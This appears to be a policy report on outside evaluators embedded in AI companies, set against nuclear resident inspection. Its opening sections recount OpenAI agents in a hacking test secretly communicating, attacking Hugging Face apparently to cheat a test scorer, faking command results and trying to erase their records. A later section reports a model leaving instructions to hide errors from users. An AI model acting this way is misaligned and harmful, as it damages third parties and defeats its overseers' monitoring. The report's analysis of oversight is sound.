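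The timing also shows how periodic reviews can miss problems. OpenAI's agents began using unauthorised message boards during training in May, two months after the review period ended, and attacked another company in July. METR tentatively planned its next review for late 2026, so the whole episode fell between reviews. If a four-week review takes place every nine months, a problem that lasts ten weeks has only about a 36 per cent chance of overlapping with one. METR was right in its general warning but could not alert OpenAI to the episode while it was happening.

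### Six days on the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were each supposed to work alone on a test of hacking skills found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Many of their tasks were impossible to complete as intended, and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the attack seemed mainly an attempt to learn how the test's automated scorer worked so that the agents could cheat it.

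Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR investigated on OpenAI's premises with Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist. They planned to stay two days at the end of July, but OpenAI invited them back twice in August, for six days in total. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reported thousands of agents on the message board. METR's lower figure is probably more reliable, because the investigators could trace messages to the agents that wrote them.

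For the first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, chosen by searching for signs of the break-in. After the investigators pointed out that this left gaps, OpenAI provided a broader set for the third visit, bringing the total to about 1,300. The investigators also had 1.2 million entries from the message board, which made up more than 70,000 messages and files. To check whether OpenAI had handed over the relevant records, they sensibly picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agents that had written them. They concluded that the transcripts they had covered the agents responsible for well over 95 per cent of the board's activity.

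The extra days also let the investigators correct a mistake. They had first thought that "PHASEONE", a term that kept appearing in the messages, was a stage of some joint project. On the third visit they learned that it was an agent's name, usually that of an agent that had assigned work to hundreds of others. They would not have learned this in a two-day investigation. Someone who already knew OpenAI's systems might have avoided the mistake, or at least found the right person to ask sooner.

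Many of the transcripts were far too long to read in full, so the investigators had AI agents do most of the reading, using about $400,000 in free computing credits from OpenAI. These agents made errors that went unnoticed for some time, such as leaving a large amount of data out of a chart. They also tended to accept the reasoning of the agents they were reading about. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack, and METR could not rule out that the model had misled the investigators.

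The investigators could not query the research model behind the other 95 per cent. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted that model, and that its own researchers could not use it either. The investigators could therefore study what the model had done, but could not test whether it would do the same again or something worse.

Their assignment was also narrow. OpenAI limited them to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and the agreed questions did not cover how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether OpenAI's remedies would work. According to The Decoder, METR had said that a full investigation should trace the causes and could take weeks or months. In six days, the evaluators could establish much of what happened, but not why the model was inclined to behave that way.

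### Would testing the finished models have caught it?

Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, argues that testing before release comes too late. "External deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm," he said in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). The Hugging Face attack supports his argument, because most of the agents ran on a model that OpenAI did not intend to release, so a test tied to its release would never have happened.

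METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol and published a summary on 26 June. By coincidence, OpenAI says one of its agents first gained administrator access to Artifactory on the same day. Artifactory is the internal store from which agents install software, and they later used it to exchange messages. An evaluator working through an API could not have seen this access.

A test of the final checkpoint might still have given some warning. An evaluator could have set a model impossible tasks and watched whether it cheated or went beyond its instructions. With some imagination, the evaluator could also have built a shared store and filled it with messages from other agents. The agents in July misbehaved even though they knew they were in a test, so knowing this would not necessarily have stopped them from misbehaving in an evaluator's test.

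It is hard to know which situation to build. The attack depended on a store that did not keep its users apart and on tens of thousands of agents running at once, some of them for days. OpenAI had also switched off the filters that normally block hacking requests, because they would have interfered with the test. METR thinks those filters would probably have stopped many of the agents' actions, so an evaluator testing the public version might have been reassured by its behavior. A final test could have revealed the tendency to cheat, but would probably have missed the danger of an attack on another company.

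Testing earlier checkpoints through the same API would have covered the unreleased model, but the evaluator would still not have seen what agents were doing on OpenAI's network. Apollo Research proposes a broader review of training runs, in which outsiders examine sensitive internal material and publish only their conclusions. Its argument concerns scheming, where a model secretly works against its developers, rather than this attack. Apollo thinks outsiders could build the necessary expertise by working with several developers, which is also the main advantage of the NRC's regional specialists.

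### What a resident might have noticed

OpenAI had no resident evaluator before the attack, so we can only infer what one would have seen. A resident would have had the most time to notice the message boards, which appeared in May. Several OpenAI researchers told METR that the models tended to set up such boards, though it is not clear when the researchers first noticed this. About 25 working days passed between the start of June and the restart of the tests on 7 July. With the illustrative 5 per cent daily chance of detection used earlier, a resident would have had a 72 per cent chance of noticing the boards in that time. A resident who talked to engineers every day might have heard about the boards quickly, while one who relied on official briefings might never have heard about them.

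The best opportunity probably came in early July. On Saturday 4 July the agents used Artifactory so heavily that it failed. OpenAI began a security investigation the next day and paused a number of evaluations. It dealt with the flaw that had given agents administrator access, switched to a fresh copy of Artifactory on 6 July, and approved a restart the day after. Within a day, agents were exchanging messages again. On the main board, they created folders with messages as names, which required only permission to install software.

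A resident could have asked before the restart whether the agents still had any way to communicate. The timing would have mattered, as it did with the inspector's question about insulation at Davis-Besse. A visiting auditor would probably not have heard about the failure before the tests resumed. But OpenAI's own engineers were there throughout and still approved the restart, so being present was not enough. A resident would also have needed to understand the software and be willing to delay the work.

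A resident would probably have been of little use once the attack began, because most of it happened outside office hours, as with the operators asleep at Peach Bottom. According to METR's timeline, the agents found a way to read files on a Hugging Face server at about 9.40 on Friday evening, Californian time, and were running their own programs there by Saturday morning. Many of the most important agents stopped on Saturday evening, apparently because something outside the test shut them down.

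Even during office hours, nobody could have read the output of 1,200 agents as it appeared. A resident inspector would need software that continuously searches the agents' activity and raises an alarm. Continuous access to the records may therefore matter more in an AI company than working on site permanently, although being on site makes it easier to find out what the records mean.

Good records also help auditors who visit only periodically. Anthropic began reviewing old test transcripts in July, after OpenAI's admission, and found that its own models had tried to get into government websites, according to Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites*. An auditor with the same transcripts could have found these attempts weeks after they happened. When a complete transcript exists, the event's duration in the detection formula is the time the company keeps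 the file, even if the event itself was brief.

That advantage disappears if the agents can alter the records. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts METR studied, agents had faked the result of at least one command. The fakes it found were small, obvious experiments, and it saw no agent succeed in erasing its history, though some were trying to. The NRC does not have this problem, because the equipment it inspects cannot edit the operators' log. Someone who watches events as they happen, or who keeps a separate copy of the records, is more likely to notice a change than an auditor who arrives months later.

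### What the short engagements leave open

None of the on-site engagements lasted much more than three weeks or involved more than three evaluators. They show that outsiders can work inside an AI company and find things its staff had missed, but not what a continuous presence would catch. Nobody planted known faults to see how many the evaluators would find, or sent a second team to look for the same faults from outside.

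The companies had also agreed to every visit. We do not know what evaluators would have found if they had arrived unannounced or visited a company that did not want them. We also do not know whether the monitoring stayed as good after they left.

Three weeks is also too short to show how evaluators' candour changes over time, though METR has been open about the pressures it already faces. It says free access to companies' models gives it a reason to stay on good terms with them. NPR adds that METR works in a research centre that also hosts staff from AI companies, and that some people involved in one of its evaluations had close personal relationships with such staff. METR kept some unflattering claims out of the Frontier Risk Report because they were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. During the Hugging Face investigation, it worried that a harsh report might discourage companies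 from inviting outsiders again, and acknowledged this affected some of its editing decisions. It stands by its conclusions in both reports.

These disclosures are to METR's credit, and they don't show that it softened anything important. But they suggest that rotation would do less for AI evaluators than for nuclear inspectors. An NRC resident inspector who moves to another plant leaves most local friends behind. AI evaluators belong to a field of a few dozen organisations, and an evaluator who moves from OpenAI to Anthropic may keep the same friends and still depend on the goodwill of both companies.

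### The evaluators who began in November

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four outside organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks. METR will make two assessments, one of monitoring and one of alignment (whether a model does what its developers intend), focusing on OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error. Goodfire will analyse models during training. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests. Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice.

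According to the blogger thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months, more than five times as long as any earlier on-site engagement. They will have access to selected training checkpoints and to records of behaviour that OpenAI's monitoring has flagged, neither of which an ordinary pre-release test would include. Critics in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) thought the assignments were too narrow and the access to employees too limited.

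None of the four appears to have published results by late November. Apollo has promised two reports, and if its team started when OpenAI announced the agreements, its four months will end in March 2027.

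## The terms on which AI companies admit embedded evaluators

Apollo's team will work at OpenAI under an agreement that limits whom it can question and what it can publish. Six METR employees moved into Anthropic's offices on broader terms a month before OpenAI announced that agreement. No law required either company to admit evaluators, so what they can do depends on the terms they negotiated.

### What the companies promised

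The heads of both companies made their promises on 12 September 2026. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI companies should improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. As a first step, he proposed that every leading company give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess finished models and how the company trains them. Anthropic committed to this step regardless of what its rivals did.

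Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) reports that Anthropic pledged to give evaluators desks, entry badges, company laptops and permissions comparable to those of its own risk teams. Evaluators could talk to employees directly and publish without Anthropic's editorial control. Anthropic could remove sensitive information, but not a finding merely because it was unfavourable. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei as writing that "permanent" evaluators could check a company's practices "at the level of nuts and bolts", which is close to the job of an NRC resident inspector.

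Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied the same day on X. He called independent evaluators with employee-like access a good idea and said OpenAI would adopt it too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Later that month, OpenAI added that a company and its assessors should agree on scope and access before testing begins. This suggested narrower access than employees have, since they don't normally agree in advance on every question they may look into.

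At the end of September, President Trump and leading AI executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary document with four safety measures. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* lists the companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. One of the measures is independent evaluation, which Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes as a pledge to work with "independent external auditors or evaluators". The accord does not specify how these evaluators should work, so a company could apparently comply by hiring a periodic auditor without embedding anyone.

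### METR's team at Anthropic

Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving METR's team employee-like access. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that the six evaluators have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk teams. Anthropic's employees may share information with the evaluators as they would with a colleague who works on alignment, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026).

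Anthropic does not give its embedded evaluators access to customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture (basic design) of its models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that the company fears leaks of the architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies. Anthropic generally tries to share such details after an internal review if the stakes justify it. Evaluators judging whether monitoring works might need to know the architecture, because it can affect how much of a model's reasoning appears as text that people can read and monitor.

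METR can publish its views on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed. METR's freedom therefore depends on the categories. The three that UA.News lists are the same subjects that are off limits to METR, so METR mostly cannot see that material. The full list presumably also covers things METR can see, such as details of training and computing power, which Anthropic regards as commercially sensitive.

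Other METR staff also cannot see what the six evaluators are doing, even if they work with Anthropic on other projects. This protects Anthropic's secrets but limits comparison between companies. If METR's team at Anthropic finds a weakness that its colleagues at OpenAI should look for, it may be unable to tell them.

METR takes no money from Anthropic or other AI companies. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites* reports that its funding comes from individuals, philanthropic organisations and public bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute. This avoids the damaging arrangement in Gujarat, where factories paid their own auditors. But Anthropic still chose METR, and an evaluator that wants to keep its access has some reason to avoid annoying the company that grants it.

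A team of six is also small. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, thinks a team of that size will spend most of its time just keeping up with internal documents. He is probably right that six people cannot audit a whole AI company. The NRC's resident inspectors at Davis-Besse could not follow up every problem report either. A small team can still be useful if it chooses for itself what to sample, but nobody should be reassured when it reports nothing about a subject.

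Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place examiners inside the largest banks, but admits the parallel is imperfect. Krell objected that the teams at banks are larger, with rotating staff and decades of experience behind them. A more important difference is that a bank cannot send away the agency its examiners work for. Even with that protection, examiners at the New York Fed deferred to the banks, so the comparison is less reassuring than Anthropic may have intended.

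### Anthropic's other evaluators

Anthropic is setting up three tiers of access for evaluators. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may criticise. METR is the only evaluator in the top tier, which has similar publication rights and adds employee-like access.

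SecureBio, which is in the lowest tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish afterwards. This gives SecureBio a reason to be agreeable during the review, even if nobody intends it to. The favours in Tirole's model of collusion worked in much the same way, without any payment.

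Anthropic argues in its defence that new evaluators need time to learn how its models work and to build a relationship with the company. A newcomer could misread a test or accidentally reveal a secret. But rights to comment on drafts and redact secrets would deal with these problems, so neither problem requires a right to stop the whole report.

In September, before METR's team arrived, Anthropic named Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting company Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Faculty's planned work includes evaluating models, deliberately trying to make them misbehave, and assessing whether they behave as intended. In early October, Anthropic and Faculty were still working out what Faculty could see and how it would report.

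Faculty's independence is more doubtful than METR's. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic and Accenture have each committed at least $1 billion to developing new safeguards. Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is large enough that it might meet these criteria even with a billion-dollar partnership, but a consultancy can want to avoid embarrassing a partner it doesn't depend on. Some critics of private evaluators have compared the problem to accounting firms' conflicts of interest.

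### OpenAI's agreements

OpenAI said on 16 November that it offers its four assessors "some of the same internal resources our researchers use". Each organisation's access depends on its task.

METR's first assignment at OpenAI seems to allow the most independent judgement. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors missed. Within that run, METR sets its own priorities and can repeat its searches and experiments as it learns more. It can query relevant checkpoints and read records of what the model did during training and tests. The second assignment, a new test of OpenAI's monitoring, was still only a preliminary agreement when OpenAI announced it.

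Goodfire's work is closer to consulting. Its researchers study the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will also publish some of the findings. The blogger thezvi thinks this looks much like contract work, and relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal is a good sign of Goodfire's independence, but a company that might buy its evaluator has an unusual kind of influence over it.

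Apollo's terms are the most detailed that either company's evaluators have made public. Its six people will test four claims about subversion, by which they mean a model secretly working against its developers:

1. Training did not reward subversion.
2. Demanding tests, including deliberate attempts to provoke subversion, do not bring it out.
3. Models have not attempted it while OpenAI was using them internally.
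4. OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI has published evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol, during its training, began leaving instructions for future versions of itself to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users. An evaluator who sees only the finished model might find such behaviour without learning what encouraged it. Apollo's embedded researchers will have access to code, training data, the rewards the model received and, where available, its reasoning. They can also query intermediate checkpoints.

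However, Apollo's access covers only the agreed claims and particular models and periods. The choice of periods may matter more than the four months Apollo spends on site. Suppose OpenAI trains and uses models all year, and the agreement covers records from 120 days. A problem that starts at a random time and lasts ten days has a 130/365, or about 36 per cent, chance of overlapping with those records. If Apollo could search the whole year's records in the same four months, it would have some chance of finding any problem that had left a trace.

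OpenAI can also withhold information if providing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk, or expose intellectual property. It has agreed not to withhold anything merely because it is unfavourable. This promise is useful but hard to check, because a training record can contain both a trade secret and an embarrassing failure, and Apollo would have to judge OpenAI's reason for withholding the record without seeing what it contains.

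### Talking to employees

The two companies' terms may differ most in practice on who can talk to the evaluators. Apollo can question only employees OpenAI approves, though it can suggest names. If anyone else approaches the team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages.

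Remarks and tips from staff have exposed problems at nuclear sites, such as the gap in Pantex's emergency plan and the sleeping operators at Peach Bottom. Several OpenAI researchers also knew about their models' message boards, though perhaps not from the start.

Suppose five employees know about a problem, and OpenAI has approved a tenth of its staff without regard to what they know. The chance that at least one of the five is approved is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 per cent. It would be lower if OpenAI had approved mainly managers, who may hear about problems late. Even an approved employee may not think to mention the problem, especially if the evaluator doesn't know to ask.

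A second restriction bars Apollo from publishing what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. The restriction protects OpenAI from rumours and honest mistakes, and a careful evaluator would want a second source anyway. But to ask for confirmation, Apollo has to tell OpenAI what it heard, and with a short list of approved employees, managers could often guess who said it.

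OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the list. Access to Slack is harder to replace, because employees' messages to each other show what worried them before they knew an outsider would ask. An NRC resident inspector gets something similar from operators' logs, the corrective action system and the morning meeting.

### Control over what evaluators publish

The companies resisted evaluators' editorial independence more in private than their public statements suggested. Reuters, in a report carried by The Indian Express, cited two people who said that on 5 October, three weeks after Amodei had promised the opposite, both companies were still seeking strict control over publication. By 8 October the talks between Anthropic and some evaluators appeared to have changed. Reuters also saw an existing contract that can bar evaluators from publishing confidential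 information without the company's consent.

Anthropic replied that this description did not fit all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it already knew had control of their methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said that it wanted only to redact confidential information, not to approve the full text of reports, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. The people Reuters spoke to were anonymous and may have had a stake in the negotiations, but Anthropic's answer confirms that some of its evaluators need permission to publish.

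Companies worry most that evaluators will take secrets to rivals. The worry is reasonable because the same few organisations work for several competitors, and a training method can be worth a great deal to a rival that doesn't have it. One proposal was to bar people embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. That would make it somewhat harder to compare companies but leave evaluators free to do their work. Another was to have company employees watch the evaluators work, which would do more harm because staff are unlikely to speak frankly in front of an observer. NRC rules give resident inspectors a private office for the same reason.

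A METR study that began before the September pledges is the best example so far of how redaction affects a report. METR used internal data and staff interviews to examine how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It found that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that the evaluators could share their main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative.

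Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder for others to check. He argued that revealing what drove the acceleration would have shown rivals how to achieve it and increased the risks that worried METR. This is stronger than the usual argument for commercial secrecy, and it might be correct. It is also convenient for Anthropic, because the information most useful to a rival is often what a reader needs to judge the risk.

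METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing their contents. The table makes it much harder for a company to remove evidence unnoticed. But readers still have to trust METR's account of what the missing evidence showed, which in the terms of the collusion models is a soft judgement based on hard evidence that only METR saw. METR also acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, which is when other experts' opinions would be most useful.

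McCandlish called the study separate from the new embedded evaluators. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the study, whereas the October agreement limits redactions to set categories. Comparing METR's first report under that agreement with this study should show whether the categories are narrow in practice.

### The evaluators' own conditions

Outside researchers had set out what they wanted before either company announced its terms with METR or Apollo. On 18 September the AI Evaluator Forum published an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which more than 200 researchers eventually signed, among them the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. The signatories ask for five things:

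- Evaluators should be independent and keep full editorial control. The company should not own or govern them, do other significant business with them, or make their pay depend on what they find.
- Each company should admit several organisations with different expertise, and let them say where they disagree.
- Evaluators should be open about their methods, access and findings, and be able to speak to the company's board without a filter. Redactions should have a time limit and protect only critical interests.
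- Companies should not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, and evaluators should have funding that survives a dispute.
- Evaluators should have the same access as senior employees who do similar risk assessments, including candid one-to-one conversations with staff.

METR's agreement with Anthropic comes fairly close to the letter's terms. The clearest gap is that METR does not get access to model architecture, while the letter allows exceptions only for sensitive data that belongs to customers and other third parties. Apollo's agreement falls well short of the letter's terms on access, and Faculty's links with Anthropic are hard to reconcile with the letter's condition on other business. It is less clear whether either company has accepted unfiltered contact with its board or any protection against retaliation.

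The letter does not rule out payment by the company, provided that the payment does not depend on the findings. That condition seems too weak on its own, because an evaluator on a fixed fee still knows that the company may not hire it again. The condition on secure funding is therefore at least as important. Rumman Chowdhury, who heads Humane Intelligence and signed the letter, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

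Some of the signatories work for organisations that could expect to become embedded evaluators, so they were partly bargaining on their own behalf, though not from a strong position. Jacob Steinhardt, the head of Transluce, signed the letter in a personal capacity, and two months later Transluce accepted an assignment at OpenAI that, by Von Arx's account, did not include access to internal messages. An organisation may reasonably prefer limited access to none, particularly if a less demanding competitor would take its place, but if every evaluator reasons this way, the company can set the terms.

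### Whether OpenAI kept its promise

Critics think OpenAI has delivered less than Altman promised, and they are right if "employee-like access" is given its plain meaning. Few employees have to get the company's approval for their conversations or work without its main messaging system. thezvi notes that OpenAI presented the agreements as a way to fulfill the White House accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. The accord asks only for independent evaluation, so OpenAI can plausibly meet it without meeting the pledge.

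OpenAI answers that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the assessors had deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. The claim about standards is only partly convincing. No standard is agreed or legally binding, but the Forum had published its conditions two months earlier, and METR had proposed in October that developers allow private staff interviews and timely publication. The relationships may still deepen as OpenAI expects. Apollo itself called the pilot an ambitious first step towards broader rights, and a company could sensibly start small with outsiders who will handle its most valuable secrets.

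OpenAI's dismissal of three employees who worked on safety added to the doubts. The three later said they worried that the company was going back on its promise of embedded evaluators. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack. He wrote that embedded auditing would work only if auditors had an employee's access instead of a specific assignment, and called Altman's September statement an "awkward overpromise".

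OpenAI defended its evaluation programme to NPR, but NPR's report does not include the company's reasons for the dismissals. It would therefore be wrong to conclude that OpenAI dismissed Korbak for helping evaluators or criticising their terms. His experience makes him well placed to judge what access outsiders need, although losing his job may also make him judge OpenAI harshly. Whatever the company's reasons, the dismissals could make other employees more cautious about talking to evaluators, and a longer list of approved names would not fix that.

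OpenAI also had legal reasons to be careful about what outsiders published. California sued the company in the week it announced the agreements, and the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents involving a "loss of control", according to ITPro. A candid evaluation could become evidence in such a case, so OpenAI could have a motive to restrict evaluators even if it wants to learn what they find.

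### How the terms compare with those of nuclear inspectors

The table sets the two best-documented agreements beside the position of resident inspectors at the NRC and the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board.

| Term | NRC resident | Board resident | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right of entry | Federal regulation | Federal law, with no fine for refusal | Agreement with the company | Agreement covering set claims, models and periods |
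| Length | Permanent post; long-standing limit of seven years for each inspector, which the commissioners voted in 2025 to raise to ten | Permanent post | Pledged as ongoing | Four months |
| Who pays | The NRC, mostly from fees on the industry | Federal government | METR's donors | Unclear |
| Talking to staff | In private, in an office at the plant | Legal right, sometimes restricted in practice | Staff may share information as with colleagues | Approved staff only, unless OpenAI is involved |
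| Publication | The agency publishes its reports | Weekly reports, suspended in summer 2026 | No veto, but redactions in set categories | Two reports, with redactions and limits on using staff's statements |
| Power to compel | The agency can fine a company or shut a reactor | Can make recommendations that need a public reply | None | None |

In its daily work, METR's team at Anthropic resembles NRC resident inspectors more than Apollo's team does. Apollo's team is closer to a regional inspection team. Both can be valuable, but METR's is better placed to notice how a company changes from month to month.

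The last row matters most when the company and its overseer disagree. METR's nearest equivalent is the Board, which also relies on persuasion and publicity. Although the Board has a legal right to information, the Department of Energy cut off its access to meetings and databases in 2026. Anthropic could do the same to METR without breaking any law on admitting evaluators, though it might breach their agreement. METR would then have to decide whether to complain publicly or keep what access remained.

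A public complaint could hurt Anthropic, which is preparing to sell shares on the stock market and has cited the evaluators as a reason to trust it. This gives METR some leverage for now. In one respect METR is better off than the Board, which has stopped publishing its residents' reports. But the threat of reputational damage is a weaker protection than the threat of a fine. It works best on companies that care what the public thinks of their safety, and those are probably not the companies that most need inspection.

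### Other companies and the call for a law

More leading AI companies have so far endorsed embedded evaluators than have announced agreements to admit them. In September the AI Evaluator Forum cited supportive posts by Elon Musk of xAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft. Google, Meta and xAI also signed the White House accord, but by the end of November none of the three appeared to have announced an embedded team like METR's at Anthropic.

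In September, Amodei had called for governments to require other companies to match Anthropic's commitment. In November, he went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) and outlined a law on frontier AI, the most advanced models. Its five elements were embedded evaluators, risk assessments, testing and auditing, limits on how fast AI may improve itself, and a slower overall pace of development. He said that Anthropic had begun to follow these principles voluntarily and hoped to formalise its steps over time.

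## Proposals for continuous oversight of AI training and deployment

A law like the one Amodei outlined would have to specify how often evaluators inspect companies, what they may examine and who acts on their findings. Researchers and legislators disagree on all three. Some want outsiders stationed at each leading company year-round, while Illinois has chosen an annual audit.

### The main designs

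The most detailed case for continuous presence is *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, which Jacob Charnock and colleagues wrote after Amodei and Altman made their promises in September 2026. Under their plan, evaluators would work at a company permanently, with the same access as employees who do similar risk assessments. They would examine, at a minimum, how the company monitors the AI agents it uses internally, what stops those agents from reaching systems they shouldn't, and whether the models are aligned. The plan would allow repeated shorter reviews only as a stopgap while evaluators are scarce.

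The evaluators would publish a detailed report at least every three months, and the company would have to say which recommendations it accepted and why it declined the others. California's SB 53 already requires developers to send the state a summary of their own assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, by default every three months. Officials could compare the evaluators' reports with these summaries.

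A named senior employee would have to answer for the company's response. Evaluators could take serious or unresolved concerns to the board or a similar body, such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, and eventually to a government agency. The first two steps stay inside the company. Charnock and colleagues admit that companies may be less willing to volunteer if evaluators can go to the government. The last step therefore probably needs a law.

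Under the principles that Apollo Research published on 30 September, evaluators test specific claims a company makes about its own safety and report the results publicly. The four claims about subversion in Apollo's agreement with OpenAI follow this approach. A stated claim gives evaluators a clear question, and the company can't easily dismiss an unwelcome answer as irrelevant. However, nobody examines dangers that the company has made no claim about, which a resident inspector with a general brief is better placed to notice.

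Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) describes three kinds of work that outsiders could do during training. Testing checkpoints is the easiest to arrange. In the simplest version, evaluators send the company a fixed set of tests to run, but they learn more if they can query the checkpoints themselves and follow up on odd answers. Data inspections go further and examine what the model learned from and what it was rewarded for. In a process review, evaluators read the company's record of what went wrong during training and how its engineers responded.

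Process reviews address a problem that no single checkpoint would reveal. Suppose engineers see alarming statements in a model's reasoning and respond by training it on examples of nicer reasoning. Doing this once may be sensible, but doing it every time something alarming appears may teach the model to make its reasoning look acceptable without changing its aims. Apollo Research concedes that nobody yet knows how much of this training is too much.

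Companies' main objection to such deep access is that secrets will leak. Apollo Research distinguishes between training data and training methods. Data is valuable to a rival mostly in bulk, so a company can keep it on its own machines and limit how much leaves them. A training method may fit into a few sentences that an evaluator can remember, so technical controls can't protect it and companies have to rely on contracts. They could also let evaluators practise on old training runs, whose secrets matter less. Charnock and colleagues point out that evaluators bound by a cooling-off period might be less of a risk than the company's own engineers, who may be free to move straight to a competitor.

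*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes combining continuous and periodic oversight. Auditors would periodically study slow-moving matters, such as governance and safety culture, in depth. A major release or serious incident would trigger an extra review, and software would continuously monitor for fast changes, such as altered settings. Auditors would list the assumptions behind each conclusion, and the conclusion would lapse when those assumptions stopped being true.

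Brundage and colleagues also grade audits by how much confidence the results deserve. Level 1 matches the best current practice and relies heavily on what the company provides. Level 2, their near-term goal for the leading companies, requires more non-public information and covers the whole organisation. At level 4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but Brundage and colleagues say neither level 3 nor level 4 is feasible yet.

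Illinois's SB 315 is much less ambitious. From 2028, large frontier developers must hire a third party each year to audit their compliance with the law's requirements, which include publishing a safety framework. The law's great advantage is that a company can't cancel the audit when it falls out with the auditor. But a company could comply with a weak framework, and AI development can move a long way between annual audits.

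A federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would reserve continuous oversight for the largest companies. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a forum post about the bill, developers with at least $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would need an annual audit. Those that reach $5 billion and $10 billion on the same measures would also need ongoing assessment by a licensed outside organisation. Roughly five companies would meet these higher thresholds.

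| Design | How often outsiders look | Main task | Who acts on serious findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded assessments | Continuously, with reports at least quarterly | Examine monitoring, controls and alignment | Senior employee, then board, eventually government |
| Claim-based evaluation | During training or an agreed period | Test the company's safety claims | The company |
| Graded auditing | At intervals, after major events, and continuously by software | Verify claims and practices across the company | Mainly the company |
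| Illinois's SB 315 | Yearly | Audit compliance with the law | The company, under the law |
| FRONTIER Act | Yearly, plus ongoing assessment of the largest | Audit and verify | The company, under the law |

### What bank supervision would add

The designs in the table rely mostly on private evaluators. *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* (Wills, 2025) instead proposes government supervisors, who can demand information and have wide discretion over how to use their powers. Because discretion is risky, Wills would use supervision only where no other form of regulation can achieve the aim, the aim is important enough to justify the risk, and supervision could work. He thinks frontier AI meets all three conditions.

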